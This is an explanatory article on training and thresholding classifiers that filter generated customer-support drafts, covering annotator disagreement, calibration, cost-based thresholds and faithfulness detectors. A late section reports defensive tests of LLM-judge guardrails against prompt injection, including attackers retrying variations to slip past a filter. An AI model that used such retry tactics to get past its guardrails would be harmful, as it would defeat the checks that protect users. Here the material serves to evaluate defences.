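loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

For any one draft, the training loss is smallest when the classifier's score equals the share of raters who voted to accept the draft. If two out of three accept it, training therefore pulls the score towards 0.67, whereas a majority label would pull it towards 1. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where people systematically disagree, the spread of votes is a much better estimate of opinion than any single vote.

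Developers can get the same average loss by entering each vote as a separate training example. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which these two simple methods beat more complicated ones. It also notes that the usual tests of soft labels check whether a model's scores match the spread of human opinion, not whether its decisions are good. The shop's filter needs good decisions because it has to either pass or block a draft that scores 0.67.

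### SQuARe: a standard in the hands of crowd workers

For SQuARe, a large project published in 2023, Lee and colleagues worked with experts in fields such as social science and law to define three categories of sensitive question: divisive issues, issues with a clear ethical norm, and requests for predictions. They then defined six types of acceptable answer, including answers that respect different opinions and answers that give only objective information. Naver's Korean language model, HyperCLOVA, generated questions from news headlines and then generated both acceptable and unacceptable answers to them.

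Crowd workers, rather than the experts, labeled the answers. Three workers judged each answer, and the majority decided. All 258 workers had passed a ten-question test, and all but one came from South Korea. Only one worker identified as LGBTQ+, although another 14 preferred not to say. The questions included "What do you think of homosexuals?", and a majority vote among three of these workers would rarely reflect the view of the group the question was about.

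The labelling took place in three rounds. Workers first judged 11,354 question-answer pairs, and Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on the results. They then had HyperCLOVA write several new answers to each question and recorded the classifier's score for each answer at successive points in training. They sent the workers the answers whose scores fluctuated most, on the theory that a classifier learns little from easy cases. The second round covered 17,694 pairs and the third 71,846.

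The selected answers were harder for the classifier. The first version was 81.2% accurate on test answers from the first round but only 66.2% on those from the second, and retraining raised the 66.2% to 70.9%. The workers found them harder too. Over the rounds, the share of answers on which all three workers agreed fell from 67.9% to 45.8%, and alpha fell from 0.51 to 0.28.

Across all rounds, alpha for acceptability was 0.30, which can be roughly checked from the published figures. All three workers agreed on 47.83% of answers. When three people split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so the observed disagreement was about 0.522 × 2/3, or 0.348. Acceptable and unacceptable labels were about equally common, so the expected disagreement was near 0.5 and alpha was about 1 − 0.348/0.5 = 0.30. This is far below the usual cut-off, but it exaggerates how much people disagree about ordinary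 answers, because Lee and colleagues deliberately chose difficult ones. Raw agreement, by contrast, would have overstated how reliable the labels were. All three workers agreed 88.86% of the time on whether an answer fitted the question, yet alpha was only 0.14, presumably because nearly every answer did fit, as in batch B.

Some disagreements reflected real differences of opinion. One answer recommended active government spending in a downturn, and the three workers who rated it chose "acceptable", "non-acceptable" and "cannot decide". Workers agreed more about why an answer was unacceptable (alpha 0.53) than about why one was acceptable (0.25). This suggests a written standard may be easier to apply if it lists faults instead of virtues.

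The final classifier was 74.6% accurate on test answers, about half of which were acceptable. Lee and colleagues used it to choose the best of eight answers to each question, then asked crowd workers to judge the chosen answers alongside single unfiltered ones.

| Generator | One answer, unfiltered | Best of eight | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA | 52.2% acceptable | 77.3% | 25.1 | 48% |
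| GPT-3 | 73.7% acceptable | 89.4% | 15.7 | 21% |

The gains that the paper reports as "about 25%" and 16% are percentage points. A classifier that was wrong about a quarter of the time still improved both generators substantially. But crowd workers supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the experiment shows that the filter learned the crowd's standard. It is unknown whether the social scientists and lawyers would have approved the same answers.

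### Do experts, crowds and LLM judges disagree?

More recent studies suggest that crowd workers can be a poor substitute for experts. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalysed ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries by three experts and five crowd workers. The two groups' average scores correlated at 0.01 to 0.07, depending on which quality of the summaries they were rating, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'.

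Each crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers weren't answering at random. Their scores varied with the news article but not detectably with the system that wrote the summary, whereas the experts' scores did vary with the system. The crowd scores were therefore of little use to a developer comparing summarisers.

Hiring more workers would not help. If one rater has reliability R₁, the average of k raters has reliability

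Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

The reliability of a single crowd worker's ratings (R₁) was about 0.49, so the average of five workers' ratings had a reliability of about 0.83. Adding more workers would only make the average of the same judgements more precise. It is unclear how much of the gap between the experts and the crowd was due to expertise, because the experts rated the summaries twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round, while the crowd rated them once.

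The pattern also appears in judgements of empathy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowd workers and language models rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Median agreement (kappa) between experts was 0.58. Agreement with the experts' median rating was 0.60 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.33 for the crowd. Crowd workers were more generous than experts on 18 of 21 measures. One worker marked a reply ("we all wish things were different") as validating when the experts considered it dismissive.

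On six of the measures, though, the people who received the support also rated it, and their ratings were closer to the crowd's (0.33) than to the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues caution that both groups may have rated generously out of politeness. Even so, a shop that wants to know whether customers feel well treated should probably ask customers, and use experts to check that replies match the returns policy.

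The expert and the crowd mostly agreed in the TikTok study, which suggests that the gap between experts and crowds depends on the task. Recognising hate speech in one's own language may require less training than checking a summary against its source. Agreement with experts can also vary by criterion for the same kind of text. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two LLM judges agreed with experts much more than the crowd did on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, both judges and the crowd had negative alphas with the experts.

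Agreement between an LLM judge and experts can also look better than it is. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), on emotional support, two experts reached a kappa of only 0.40 with each other on one criterion, while both LLM judges reached at least 0.63 with the experts' average. The paper warns that averaging removes each expert's quirks and makes the target easier to match, so the higher figures don't show that the judges outperformed the experts. Replacing people with models also leaves open whose standard applies, because models disagree with each other too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the language models it tested gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples.

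### ExpGuard: models label and bankers check

Some developers have language models produce the labels and ask experts to check only a sample. In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this approach to build a guard model for finance, medicine and law, where technical language can hide a harmful request. For example, a "haircut" in finance is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so a request for ways to obscure haircuts may be a request for help with fraud.

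Experts had little part in building the data. Choi and colleagues collected technical terms from Wikipedia, and three annotators approved a final list of 2,646. GPT-4o wrote harmful and harmless requests using these terms, and smaller models wrote the replies. Three language models from different companies then assigned each text to one of 13 categories of harm or marked it harmless. Choi and colleagues discarded any text to which no two models gave the same label, even if all three had labelled it harmful.

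Choi and colleagues describe their 2,275-item test set as expert-annotated, but experts checked only the 964 finance items. Three bank employees, who also co-wrote the paper, could see the models' verdict on each item as they labelled it. Their labels matched the models' almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for replies. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the medical and legal labels are reliable too.

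That conclusion is doubtful for two reasons. First, people who can see a machine's verdict often miss its mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught only 44% of the errors that researchers had planted. Second, the bankers were told to mark a text unsafe only if it involved breaking or evading the law. Dangerous medical advice is often legal, so agreement about financial crime is weak evidence about judgments of medical advice.

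The table compares ExpGuard with three general guard models on the replies in this test. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100, with harmful text as the positive class.

| Model | Finance | Medicine | Law | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 96.7 | 86.2 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive version) | 91.8 | 78.0 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 80.4 | 84.2 |
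| WildGuard | 82.4 | 62.8 | 83.1 | 77.4 |

ExpGuard was clearly ahead in all three fields and about level with WildGuard on public tests of general safety (78.5 against 78.8 on replies). But specialist training data explains little of its lead on replies. When Choi and colleagues retrained the model without that data, its overall score on replies fell only from 92.7 to 92.0. The data mattered much more for judging users' requests, where the score fell from 93.3 to 85.3. The rest of the lead on replies may be because the same three language models labelled both the training data and the test, so ExpGuard, unlike its rivals, was trained on the standard used in the test. The rival language models also all dated from 2024 or earlier.

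### Is disagreement noise?

One tradition treats disagreement among annotators as error. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. It starts with a provisional label for every item, works out how often each annotator departs from those labels, re-estimates the labels with more weight on the reliable annotators, and repeats until the labels settle. This works well if some annotators are careless, but if a careful minority applies a different standard, the method will class them as unreliable and give their labels less weight.

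Jafari and colleagues argue for preserving disagreement between raters. They had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to agree on how to use them. Agreement (alpha) ranged from −0.20 to 0.21, and the psychiatrists differed more over replies about suicide than over those about ADHD. One psychiatrist gave a higher score than another in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%, whereas random errors would go in both directions about equally often.

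Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was lowest on whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the second gave a 4. Averaging those scores gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right. Jafari and colleagues conclude that developers should use methods that learn from such differences instead of averaging the scores.

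It seems that a written standard could settle this particular dispute. An organisation could decide whether replies must include the reminder, add the rule to its guidelines and have the replies relabelled. Agreement would rise, but only because the organisation had made a choice, and that choice would not change the mind of a psychiatrist who thought it wrong. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training alone would have resolved the differences, since the differences came from how the psychiatrists approached their work and not from misunderstanding the instructions.

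How the shop should handle disagreement depends on what reviewers disagree about. If two of three reviewers accept the 60-day draft, the shop should correct those two, because the policy settles the question. If reviewers disagree about whether an apology is too effusive, no document can settle it, and the spread of votes is useful information about how agents will react. In either case it makes sense to store every vote, because the shop can't recover individual votes from a majority label. Lee and colleagues trained on majority votes but published the raw agreement data with SQuARe so that others could use it.

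## How is the classifier trained, and how is its threshold set?

Suppose the shop's reviewers have marked several thousand drafts acceptable or unacceptable. The shop trains a classifier on these labeled drafts to score new ones, then sets a score threshold to decide which drafts to pass or block. It needs separate data for training the classifier and setting the threshold.

### What the classifier reads

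The simplest classifier takes only the reply as input. One example is the grammar checker in *RoMe*, which was trained on CoLA and built on BERT-large, an encoder (a language model that converts text into numbers instead of generating text). It labelled 80.6% of a test set correctly, but about 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so labelling every sentence "acceptable" would score only about ten points lower.

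A classifier given only the reply can't determine whether the reply answers the customer. Batra and colleagues also give their classifier the generator's input, with a special marker between the two texts. The shop could add the relevant passage of its returns policy as a third text.

BERT reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and standard software cuts off the rest. If a long policy comes first, the draft may be cut off entirely. Newer encoders accept much longer texts, but they still receive only what the developer includes. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) tested encoders on attacks that split a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions. The encoders were given only the final question and answer. The smaller encoder missed 50.6% of harmful replies to these attacks, compared with 42.2% across all types of attack. Similarly, the shop's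 classifier would misjudge some drafts if the customer had given the purchase date three messages earlier and the input left that message out.

### From labels to scores

The encoder converts the input into a list of numbers, which is 768 long in the base version of BERT. Call this list h. A classification layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the total z into a score between 0 and 1:

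z = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

At first the weights w are random, so the scores mean nothing. Training adjusts the weights, and usually the encoder as well, to reduce the cross-entropy loss. This is the loss given earlier for soft labels, averaged over n drafts, with a yes/no label y in place of the share of votes q:

loss = −(1/n) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for an acceptable draft and 0 for an unacceptable one. The headphone draft has y = 0, so it adds −ln(1 − p) to the sum. That is 2.30 if the classifier scores the draft 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 0.11 at 0.1. A confident mistake therefore adds much more to the loss than an uncertain one. The slope of a draft's loss with respect to z is p − y, so training pushes this draft's z down nine times as hard at a score of 0.9 as at 0.1.

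The classifier needs little training. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, trained encoders for up to four passes through the data, and they usually performed best on validation data after the first. Further passes can make a model memorise its training examples. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a BERT guardrail trained for two passes, with steps 50 times larger for the new classification layer than for the encoder. Large steps could destroy the knowledge of language that the encoder already holds.

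If bad drafts are rare, a model can get a low loss while hardly learning to recognise them. When 93% of drafts are acceptable, a classifier that passes everything is 93% accurate but catches no bad drafts. The F1 score can mislead in the same way. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) has one test set in which 97% of items are malicious, and notes that flagging every item would give an F1 of 0.985.

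Developers can give the rare class more weight in the loss, or train on equal numbers of good and bad examples, as Batra and colleagues did. Both methods distort the scores. If the shop trains on a 50:50 mix but 70% of its real drafts are acceptable, the scores will be too low. The shop can correct them by multiplying the odds, p / (1 − p), by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4, which become 9.33, or a probability of about 0.90. This correction assumes that the good drafts in the training mix resemble the good drafts in use, and likewise for the bad ones.

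### Keeping the test honest

The shop should split its labelled drafts into three sets, one for training, one for validation (choosing settings and the threshold) and one for a final test. A random split isn't safe, because it can put near-copies of the same draft in different sets. Jeon and colleagues had 16 language models answer the same questions, often under several kinds of attack. With a random split, a classifier could have scored well by learning which questions tend to produce harmful answers, without judging the answers themselves. The researchers therefore kept all the answers to a question in the same set.

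The shop could do the same with customers, so that five drafts about one pair of headphones stay in the same split. It should also split by time, for instance by training on drafts through September, validating on October's and testing on November's. In use, the classifier scores drafts written after its training data, and by November the shop may sell new products or have changed its policy.

Repeatedly checking the test set also makes results look better than they are. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024) tried many settings and reported a best accuracy of 88.83%. The best settings reserved no training data for validation, so Zheng and colleagues seem to have chosen them by test accuracy, in which case some of that accuracy is due to luck.

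### Making bad examples on purpose

A good generator makes few mistakes for reviewers to label, so researchers have long made artificial ones. Dušek, Sevegnani and colleagues (2019) distorted generated sentences and trained a network to rank the less distorted version higher. Others used simple rules to delete, repeat or swap phrases, but the resulting mistakes can differ from those generators make. For example, one faulty reply from an alarm-setting assistant was "august 7th. for what time?", and the closest example that simple rules produced was "august august. for what time?"

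In 2021, Batra and colleagues tried to produce errors more like the generator's own. They used four methods:

- They trained weak generators on a quarter of the data and had them write replies for the rest.
- They added random noise to the real generator's choices as it wrote.
- They blanked out words in good replies and had BART, a general language model, fill the gaps.
- They did the same with a version of BART that they had first trained on text from the same domain.

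These methods yielded more plausible errors, such as "july 5th. for what time?" for the alarm assistant. They also produced many good replies, so a second stage sorted the results. For the weak generators' replies, another model was used to reconstruct the original data from the text, and the reply counted as acceptable if the reconstruction matched exactly. For most of the other replies, a model compared the new reply with the original. The new reply was acceptable if each implied the other, and unacceptable if they conflicted or one added something. Batra and colleagues discarded cases where that model's result was uncertain. Skipping the sorting stage lowered scores by 1.4 to 5 points.

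They trained a 124-million-parameter encoder on the results and tested it on five datasets. The table gives macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for acceptable and unacceptable replies, so the rarer class counts as much as the more common one.

| Test set | Share unacceptable | Simple rules | Recommended mix | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG (encyclopaedic facts) | 38% | 76.2 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
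| Cleaned E2E (restaurants) | 50% | 63.1 | 64.2 | 66.3 |
| ViGGO (video games) | 79% | 80.1 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| Weather | 17% | 74.4 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Alarm | 7% | 48.2 | 64.1 | 66.2 |

The recommended mix combines simple rules with the domain-trained version of BART. Its column is the fairer one to compare, because Batra and colleagues picked each "best mix" by its test results. They also tuned the thresholds on the test sets, using cross-validation, so all the scores may be a little high. The gains for ViGGO and Cleaned E2E were not statistically significant. Those two test sets were made by deliberately weakening the generators, which was also one of the methods for making training data.

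The weather and alarm results are more informative because those replies came from working generators. With the recommended mix, the weather classifier passed 95.3% of acceptable replies but also 41% of unacceptable ones, raising the acceptable share from 83.2% to 92.1%. With the simple rules, the alarm classifier caught none of the 102 unacceptable replies.

The same classifiers looked almost perfect on validation data, which was presumably synthetic. On that data, the best classifier for alarms would rank a good reply above a bad one 99.9% of the time, but its macro-F1 on real replies was only 66.2. Developers who train a classifier on synthetic errors should therefore test it on real ones.

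Batra and colleagues also started with just 500 examples of generator inputs with correct replies. A generator trained on these wrote new replies, and a second model tried to recover the inputs from them. They kept the replies whose inputs were recovered exactly, retrained both models and repeated the process, which added 8,000 examples. A classifier built from this data scored 62.1, while one built from over 20,000 real examples scored 62.4. The method therefore saves labels, but both scores are low, so the result doesn't show that 500 examples are enough for a good filter.

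### Choosing a model

Encoders are cheap to run and can be as accurate as large language models. Valdes Gonzalez compared fine-tuned encoders with prompted versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four tests of sentiment and topic. The best encoder matched or beat both language models on three. On the fourth, film reviews, the best encoder scored 94.8 and the best language model 96.5. Judging a million reviews cost $12 to $33 with an encoder and $843 to $2,120 with a language model. But the encoders weren't always faster. The most accurate encoder, running on two ordinary processor cores, took a median of 622 milliseconds per review, while GPT-4o took 345.

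Film reviews are easier to classify than the headphone draft because their sentiment is in the text itself, while judging the draft requires comparing two passages. Jeon and colleagues' task, judging replies to harmful requests, is somewhat closer to the headphone case. Their 150-million-parameter encoder took 3.6 milliseconds per reply, compared with 718 milliseconds on the same hardware for LlamaGuard 4, a fine-tuned language model with 12 billion parameters. The encoder also had a higher F1 score, 0.547 compared with 0.385. The best judge, a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.767.

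Those accuracy figures deserve little weight. Jeon and colleagues took their test labels from existing benchmarks, and say that these labels describe the prompts, not the replies. A refusal of a harmful request could therefore count as a harmful reply.

Zheng and colleagues' 67-million-parameter model matched the F1 of 0.89 reported for WildGuard, which is about 100 times its size. But the comparison is flawed because they removed ambiguous examples from their test data, while the published scores for several of the larger models counted such examples as unsafe. Their speed comparison is also odd, because they report over 140 seconds for an older LlamaGuard, while Jeon and colleagues measured under a second for a newer and larger one.

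*GLiNER Guard* (2026), which presents a family of small encoders, says that larger models are better at judging replies, working in other languages and handling ambiguous cases with long contexts. It proposes running the encoder on everything and sending only the uncertain cases to a larger model. This would suit the shop if most of its drafts are routine.

At the shop's scale, cost should rarely determine the choice of classifier. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* estimates $13.54 per million requests for a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters, and $0.17 for a much simpler classifier. Even the more expensive one costs about a thousandth of a cent per draft, far less than a support agent's time.

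Encoders give a score but no reason. Some newer guardrails write out their reasoning before the verdict, so an agent could see that a draft failed because it contained "60 days" instead of "30 days". AdaGuard, which Kazemi Rad and colleagues built on a small Google model, can write out its reasoning for every policy it checks, for none, or only for those it classifies as difficult. They first trained it on synthetic examples of all three modes, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

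To teach the model when reasoning helps, training compared its verdict after reasoning with one it gave without reasoning. The model earned 1.5 points if reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and lost 1.25 if reasoning made a right one wrong. If both verdicts were right, it earned 1 point on a difficult case and 0.8 on an easy one, which discouraged needless reasoning. Another model graded the reasoning and adjusted these rewards.

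| AdaGuard's reasoning | Average F1, six tests | F1 on unfamiliar policies | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 89.3 | 86.6 | 2.64 |
| Always | 89.7 | 88.2 | 11.55 |
| When it expects difficulty | 90.3 | 88.2 | 7.45 |

Reasoning improved accuracy only slightly overall. Near the end of training, when the model chose to reason, doing so changed a wrong verdict to a right one in about 23% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in about 17%. A written explanation can therefore be persuasive and still support the wrong verdict. The tests also covered users' inputs, not models' replies, and the unfamiliar policies came from the same synthetic process as the training data.

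### What a score means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often drafts are actually acceptable. For example, about 80% of the drafts it scores at about 0.8 should be acceptable. To check this, the shop can group validation drafts by score and count the acceptable ones in each group. A classifier can rank drafts very well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every score is too high.

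A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides z by a number T before converting it into a score:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z/T)

Developers choose the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on validation data. If T is 2, every score moves towards 0.5, so a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). The ranking of the drafts stays the same, so temperature scaling can't make a poor classifier better at telling good drafts from bad.

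*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that the language-model guardrails of the time were miscalibrated. It recommends temperature scaling when validation data exist, but notes that developers often have none for unpredictable users or unfamiliar generators. Many hosted models now don't provide the probabilities behind their answers. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is true of Anthropic's Claude interface and OpenAI's reasoning models. A developer using one of these as a judge may get only "allow" or "block", with no score to calibrate.

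### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a draft has probability p of being acceptable. Passing it risks a false pass, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false pass). Blocking it risks a false block, with an expected cost of p × C(false block). The shop should pass the draft when the first is smaller:

(1 − p) × C(false pass) < p × C(false block)

p > C(false pass) / (C(false pass) + C(false block))

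The threshold is 0.9 if a false pass is nine times as bad as a false block, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad.

These costs depend on the fallback. Suppose an agent spends $2 worth of time writing a reply whenever the filter blocks a draft, and each bad draft that passes costs $20 in refunds and apologies. A false block wastes $2. A false pass costs $18 more than blocking the draft, which would have cost $2. The ratio is 9 to 1, so the threshold is again 0.9. If agents catch most errors before sending, the average cost of a bad draft that passes the filter might fall to $4, which would lower the threshold to 0.5.

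The rule works only if p is the actual probability that a draft is acceptable. Suppose the penalty is 9 for passing a bad draft and 1 for blocking an acceptable one. If the classifier is overconfident and only 70% of the drafts it scores just above 0.9 are acceptable, passing 100 of them lets through 30 bad drafts, for a total penalty of 270. Blocking all 100 would bring a penalty of only 70. Underconfidence also raises the total penalty. If 95% of drafts scoring 0.8 are acceptable, blocking 100 of them brings a penalty of 95, while passing them would bring 45.

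### Setting a threshold without knowing the costs

Many organisations can't quantify the harm from a false promise or an awkward reply. They can instead choose a threshold by its error rates on validation data, which doesn't require calibrated scores. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, a BERT guardrail blocks text whose harmfulness score exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 0.48, it caught 86% of harmful texts. Lowering the threshold to 0.13 caught all of them, but precision fell from 93.5% to 62.9%. The published figures imply that the share of harmless texts it blocked rose from 6% to 59%.

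One approach is to fix the precision of the delivered texts and maximise recall, as Challa and colleagues did with their 98% target for weather reports. This gives users a predictable standard only while the generator's quality stays the same. Another is to limit the share of unacceptable drafts that pass, for instance to 5%, and choose the threshold with the highest recall within that limit. That share doesn't depend on how many drafts are bad, so it is better for comparing classifiers, though it can still change if the generator starts making different mistakes.

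The shop could also test thresholds in live use, much as Atlassian has, by randomly assigning agents to different thresholds and comparing refunds, complaints and time spent on replies. This measures the consequences directly, but it exposes some customers to more errors, and rare, expensive mistakes may take months to show up.

### Guarantees from a limited sample

An error rate measured on a few dozen drafts may be low by chance. Suppose the shop tests one threshold on 45 randomly chosen unacceptable drafts and the filter blocks them all. If the true false-pass rate were 5% or more, the probability of this would be at most 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%, so the shop can be 90% confident that the rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the shop would need to test 230 unacceptable drafts and have the filter block them all. If 30% of drafts are unacceptable, reviewers would have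 to label about 770 drafts to find that many.

Testing several thresholds and keeping the best makes it more likely that the chosen one passed by chance. A simple correction divides the permitted 10% chance of error by the number of thresholds tested, so each one has to pass a stricter test.

Jawad and colleagues adapted this method for LLM judges that provide no score. These judges have no threshold to adjust, so they adjusted the judge's instructions to find the prompt that passed the most harmless text while missing no more than a chosen share of violations. Their first method, CPS, writes 20 candidate prompts and tests each on separate labelled data. Their second, CRISP, repeatedly rewrites prompts in response to test results. This repetition could tailor the prompts to the test examples, so CRISP limits the information it receives about them.

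Both methods guarantee, with at least 90% confidence, that the chosen prompt's true miss rate is below the limit. The table shows CRISP's results on two tests of prompt injection (text containing instructions meant to hijack a model), with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini as the judge.

| Limit on missed attacks | BIPIA: harmless text passed | BIPIA: attacks missed | Deepset: harmless text passed | Deepset: attacks missed |
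|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 1% | 94% | 4% |
| 20% | 85% | 14% | 99% | 5% |
| 30% | 89% | 18% | 100% | 9% |
| No limit (original prompt) | 93% | 38% | 97% | 35% |

On BIPIA, meeting the strictest guarantee meant blocking 22% of harmless text, compared with 7% for the original prompt. On Deepset, the 20% and 30% limits required no trade-off, because the rewritten prompts were better than the original in both respects.

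Part of the drawback comes from having too little data. Deepset had only 149 attacks for certification, so with 20 candidates, a CPS prompt could miss at most five of them (3.4%) and still be guaranteed a miss rate of at most 10%. No CPS prompt met that limit with either judge. Across both datasets, CPS failed to certify any prompt in four of 12 settings, while CRISP always found one.

To check the guarantee, Jawad and colleagues redrew the BIPIA data 50 times and ran CRISP on each version with an older judge, GPT-4o mini. With the miss rate limited to 20%, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 of the 50 runs, and each certified prompt stayed within the limit on new test data. The average miss rate was 9%, well below the limit, so CRISP probably blocks more harmless text than it needs to.

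The evidence is weaker for model outputs. Jawad and colleagues tested two output filters, one for leaked confidential instructions and one for private information, and reported results only for a 30% limit. Ordinary prompt optimisation did about as well as CPS on both, though CPS also offered a guarantee. On the leak filter, CPS and one of the ordinary methods each passed 78% of harmless replies, but CPS missed 21% of leaks and the ordinary method missed 15%.

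The guarantee also limits only the share of bad text that passes, so the share of delivered text that is acceptable can still fall if the generator gets worse. Retrying until a draft passes weakens the protection further. Jawad and colleagues tested a similar case by giving attackers up to 100 variations of each of 30 attacks. CRISP's strictest prompt let through no more than 7% of the attacks, while a conventionally optimised prompt let through about 80%. They stress that the formal guarantee doesn't cover repeated attempts.

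It also assumes that future text comes from the same mix as the labelled sample and that the judge stays the same. The shop would therefore need new labels after changing its returns policy, its generator or the model that judges the drafts.

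## Can one classifier catch false, irrelevant and inappropriate outputs?

A single classifier can catch all three faults if its input contains the evidence for each. It needs a source, such as a shop's returns policy or a customer's order record, to detect false statements, and the customer's request to detect irrelevant replies. To detect inappropriate replies, it needs information about who will read them and what the organisation allows.

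Suppose the customer asks about returning opened headphones, and the generator writes one of these drafts:

- Draft A: "Thank you for getting in touch. Orders placed before 2 p.m. leave our warehouse the same day."
- Draft B: "Thank you for getting in touch. You have 60 days to return opened headphones."

Draft A is true but irrelevant. Draft B is relevant, but it is false because the limit is 30 days. The table shows which of these faults a classifier could find, depending on its inputs.

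| Classifier's input | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | No visible fault | No visible fault |
| Draft and request | Doesn't answer the question | No visible fault |
| Draft and shop policies | No visible fault | Contradicts the 30-day limit |
| Draft, request and policies | Doesn't answer the question | Contradicts the 30-day limit |

A text-only classifier might still block draft B if reviewers had rejected many training drafts containing "60 days". But if the shop later extended its limit to 60 days, the classifier would keep blocking drafts that say "60 days" even though they would now be correct.

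Some inappropriate text is recognisable by itself. Most of the IBM detectors that Achintalwar and colleagues built judge a text alone, but the unfaithfulness detector also needs the generator's input. Other cases depend on the setting. An offer of a £20 voucher is polite, but the shop may not allow its agents to make one. The meaning of a word can also depend on the field, as with the financial term "haircut" in ExpGuard's data.

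### Checking claims against a source

Detectors of unsupported claims are the most developed of these specialised checks. They test whether a source supports a statement, which is different from whether the statement is true. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, illustrate this with a company's rules for a free trial. The trial lasts 14 days, only new users qualify, and they must verify their identity. Eligible users may request one seven-day extension. A chatbot's answer about these rules makes five claims:

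| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted |
| Users don't need to verify their identity | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | Supported |
| Verified new users can get one seven-day extension | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | No evidence |

The claim about email support could be true, but nothing in the source supports it, so the answer would fail even without the two contradictions. Conversely, if the shop forgot to update its policy page, a detector would pass a false claim that matched the old policy.

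RT4CHART uses a language model to split the answer into claims and compare each one with short, overlapping passages of the source. It then rechecks each claim against the whole source. The claim about the extension needs this second check because no single passage contains both the eligibility rules and the extension.

An answer fails if the detector rejects any one of its claims, so long answers are more likely to fail by mistake. If the detector wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will reject 14% of sound answers with five claims and 26% of those with ten.

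RT4CHART relies on a prompted language model, but smaller trained detectors can also do well. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to judge whether a document supports a claim and explain its verdict. They had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge claims from public labelled examples and explain its verdicts. They discarded examples where the verdict disagreed with the label or the explanation didn't make a smaller model more confident of the right answer. They also selected examples for variety. After training their model on the remaining examples, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and explanations that led an untuned model to the right verdict.

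FaithLens had an average macro-F1 of 86.4 on 12 tests, which included summaries, answers based on retrieved documents, and claims that require combining several facts. MiniCheck, an earlier trained detector, scored 80.7, and GPT-5.2, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 86.1. When trained on unfiltered examples, FaithLens scored 81.2.

The average slightly overstates how well FaithLens compares with GPT-5.2, which did better on seven of the 12 tests and equally well on one. FaithLens made up the difference with large leads on two tests, one of them on summaries of meetings. On RAGTruth, where answers rely on retrieved documents much as the shop's drafts do, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 and FaithLens 86.8. FaithLens has a clearer advantage in cost. Si and colleagues spent about 10 cents on 1,200 checks with FaithLens and $15.30 on the same checks with GPT-5.2.

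A detector also needs the relevant part of the source in its input. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced an encoder that reads up to 32,000 tokens and compared it with a model limited to 8,000. Both were tested on 337 replies, half with inserted errors, about documents averaging 17,500 tokens. The shorter limit cut off part of the input in 95% of cases. Recall for unsupported text was 55% with the longer limit and 6% with the shorter one.

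The low recall shows that the detector missed nearly all the inserted errors when half the evidence was missing. A shop that cut its policy short might therefore see few warnings and wrongly conclude that its drafts were sound. Even with the longer limit, the detector missed almost half of the unsupported text, and the published scores imply that slightly more than half of what it flagged was a false alarm.

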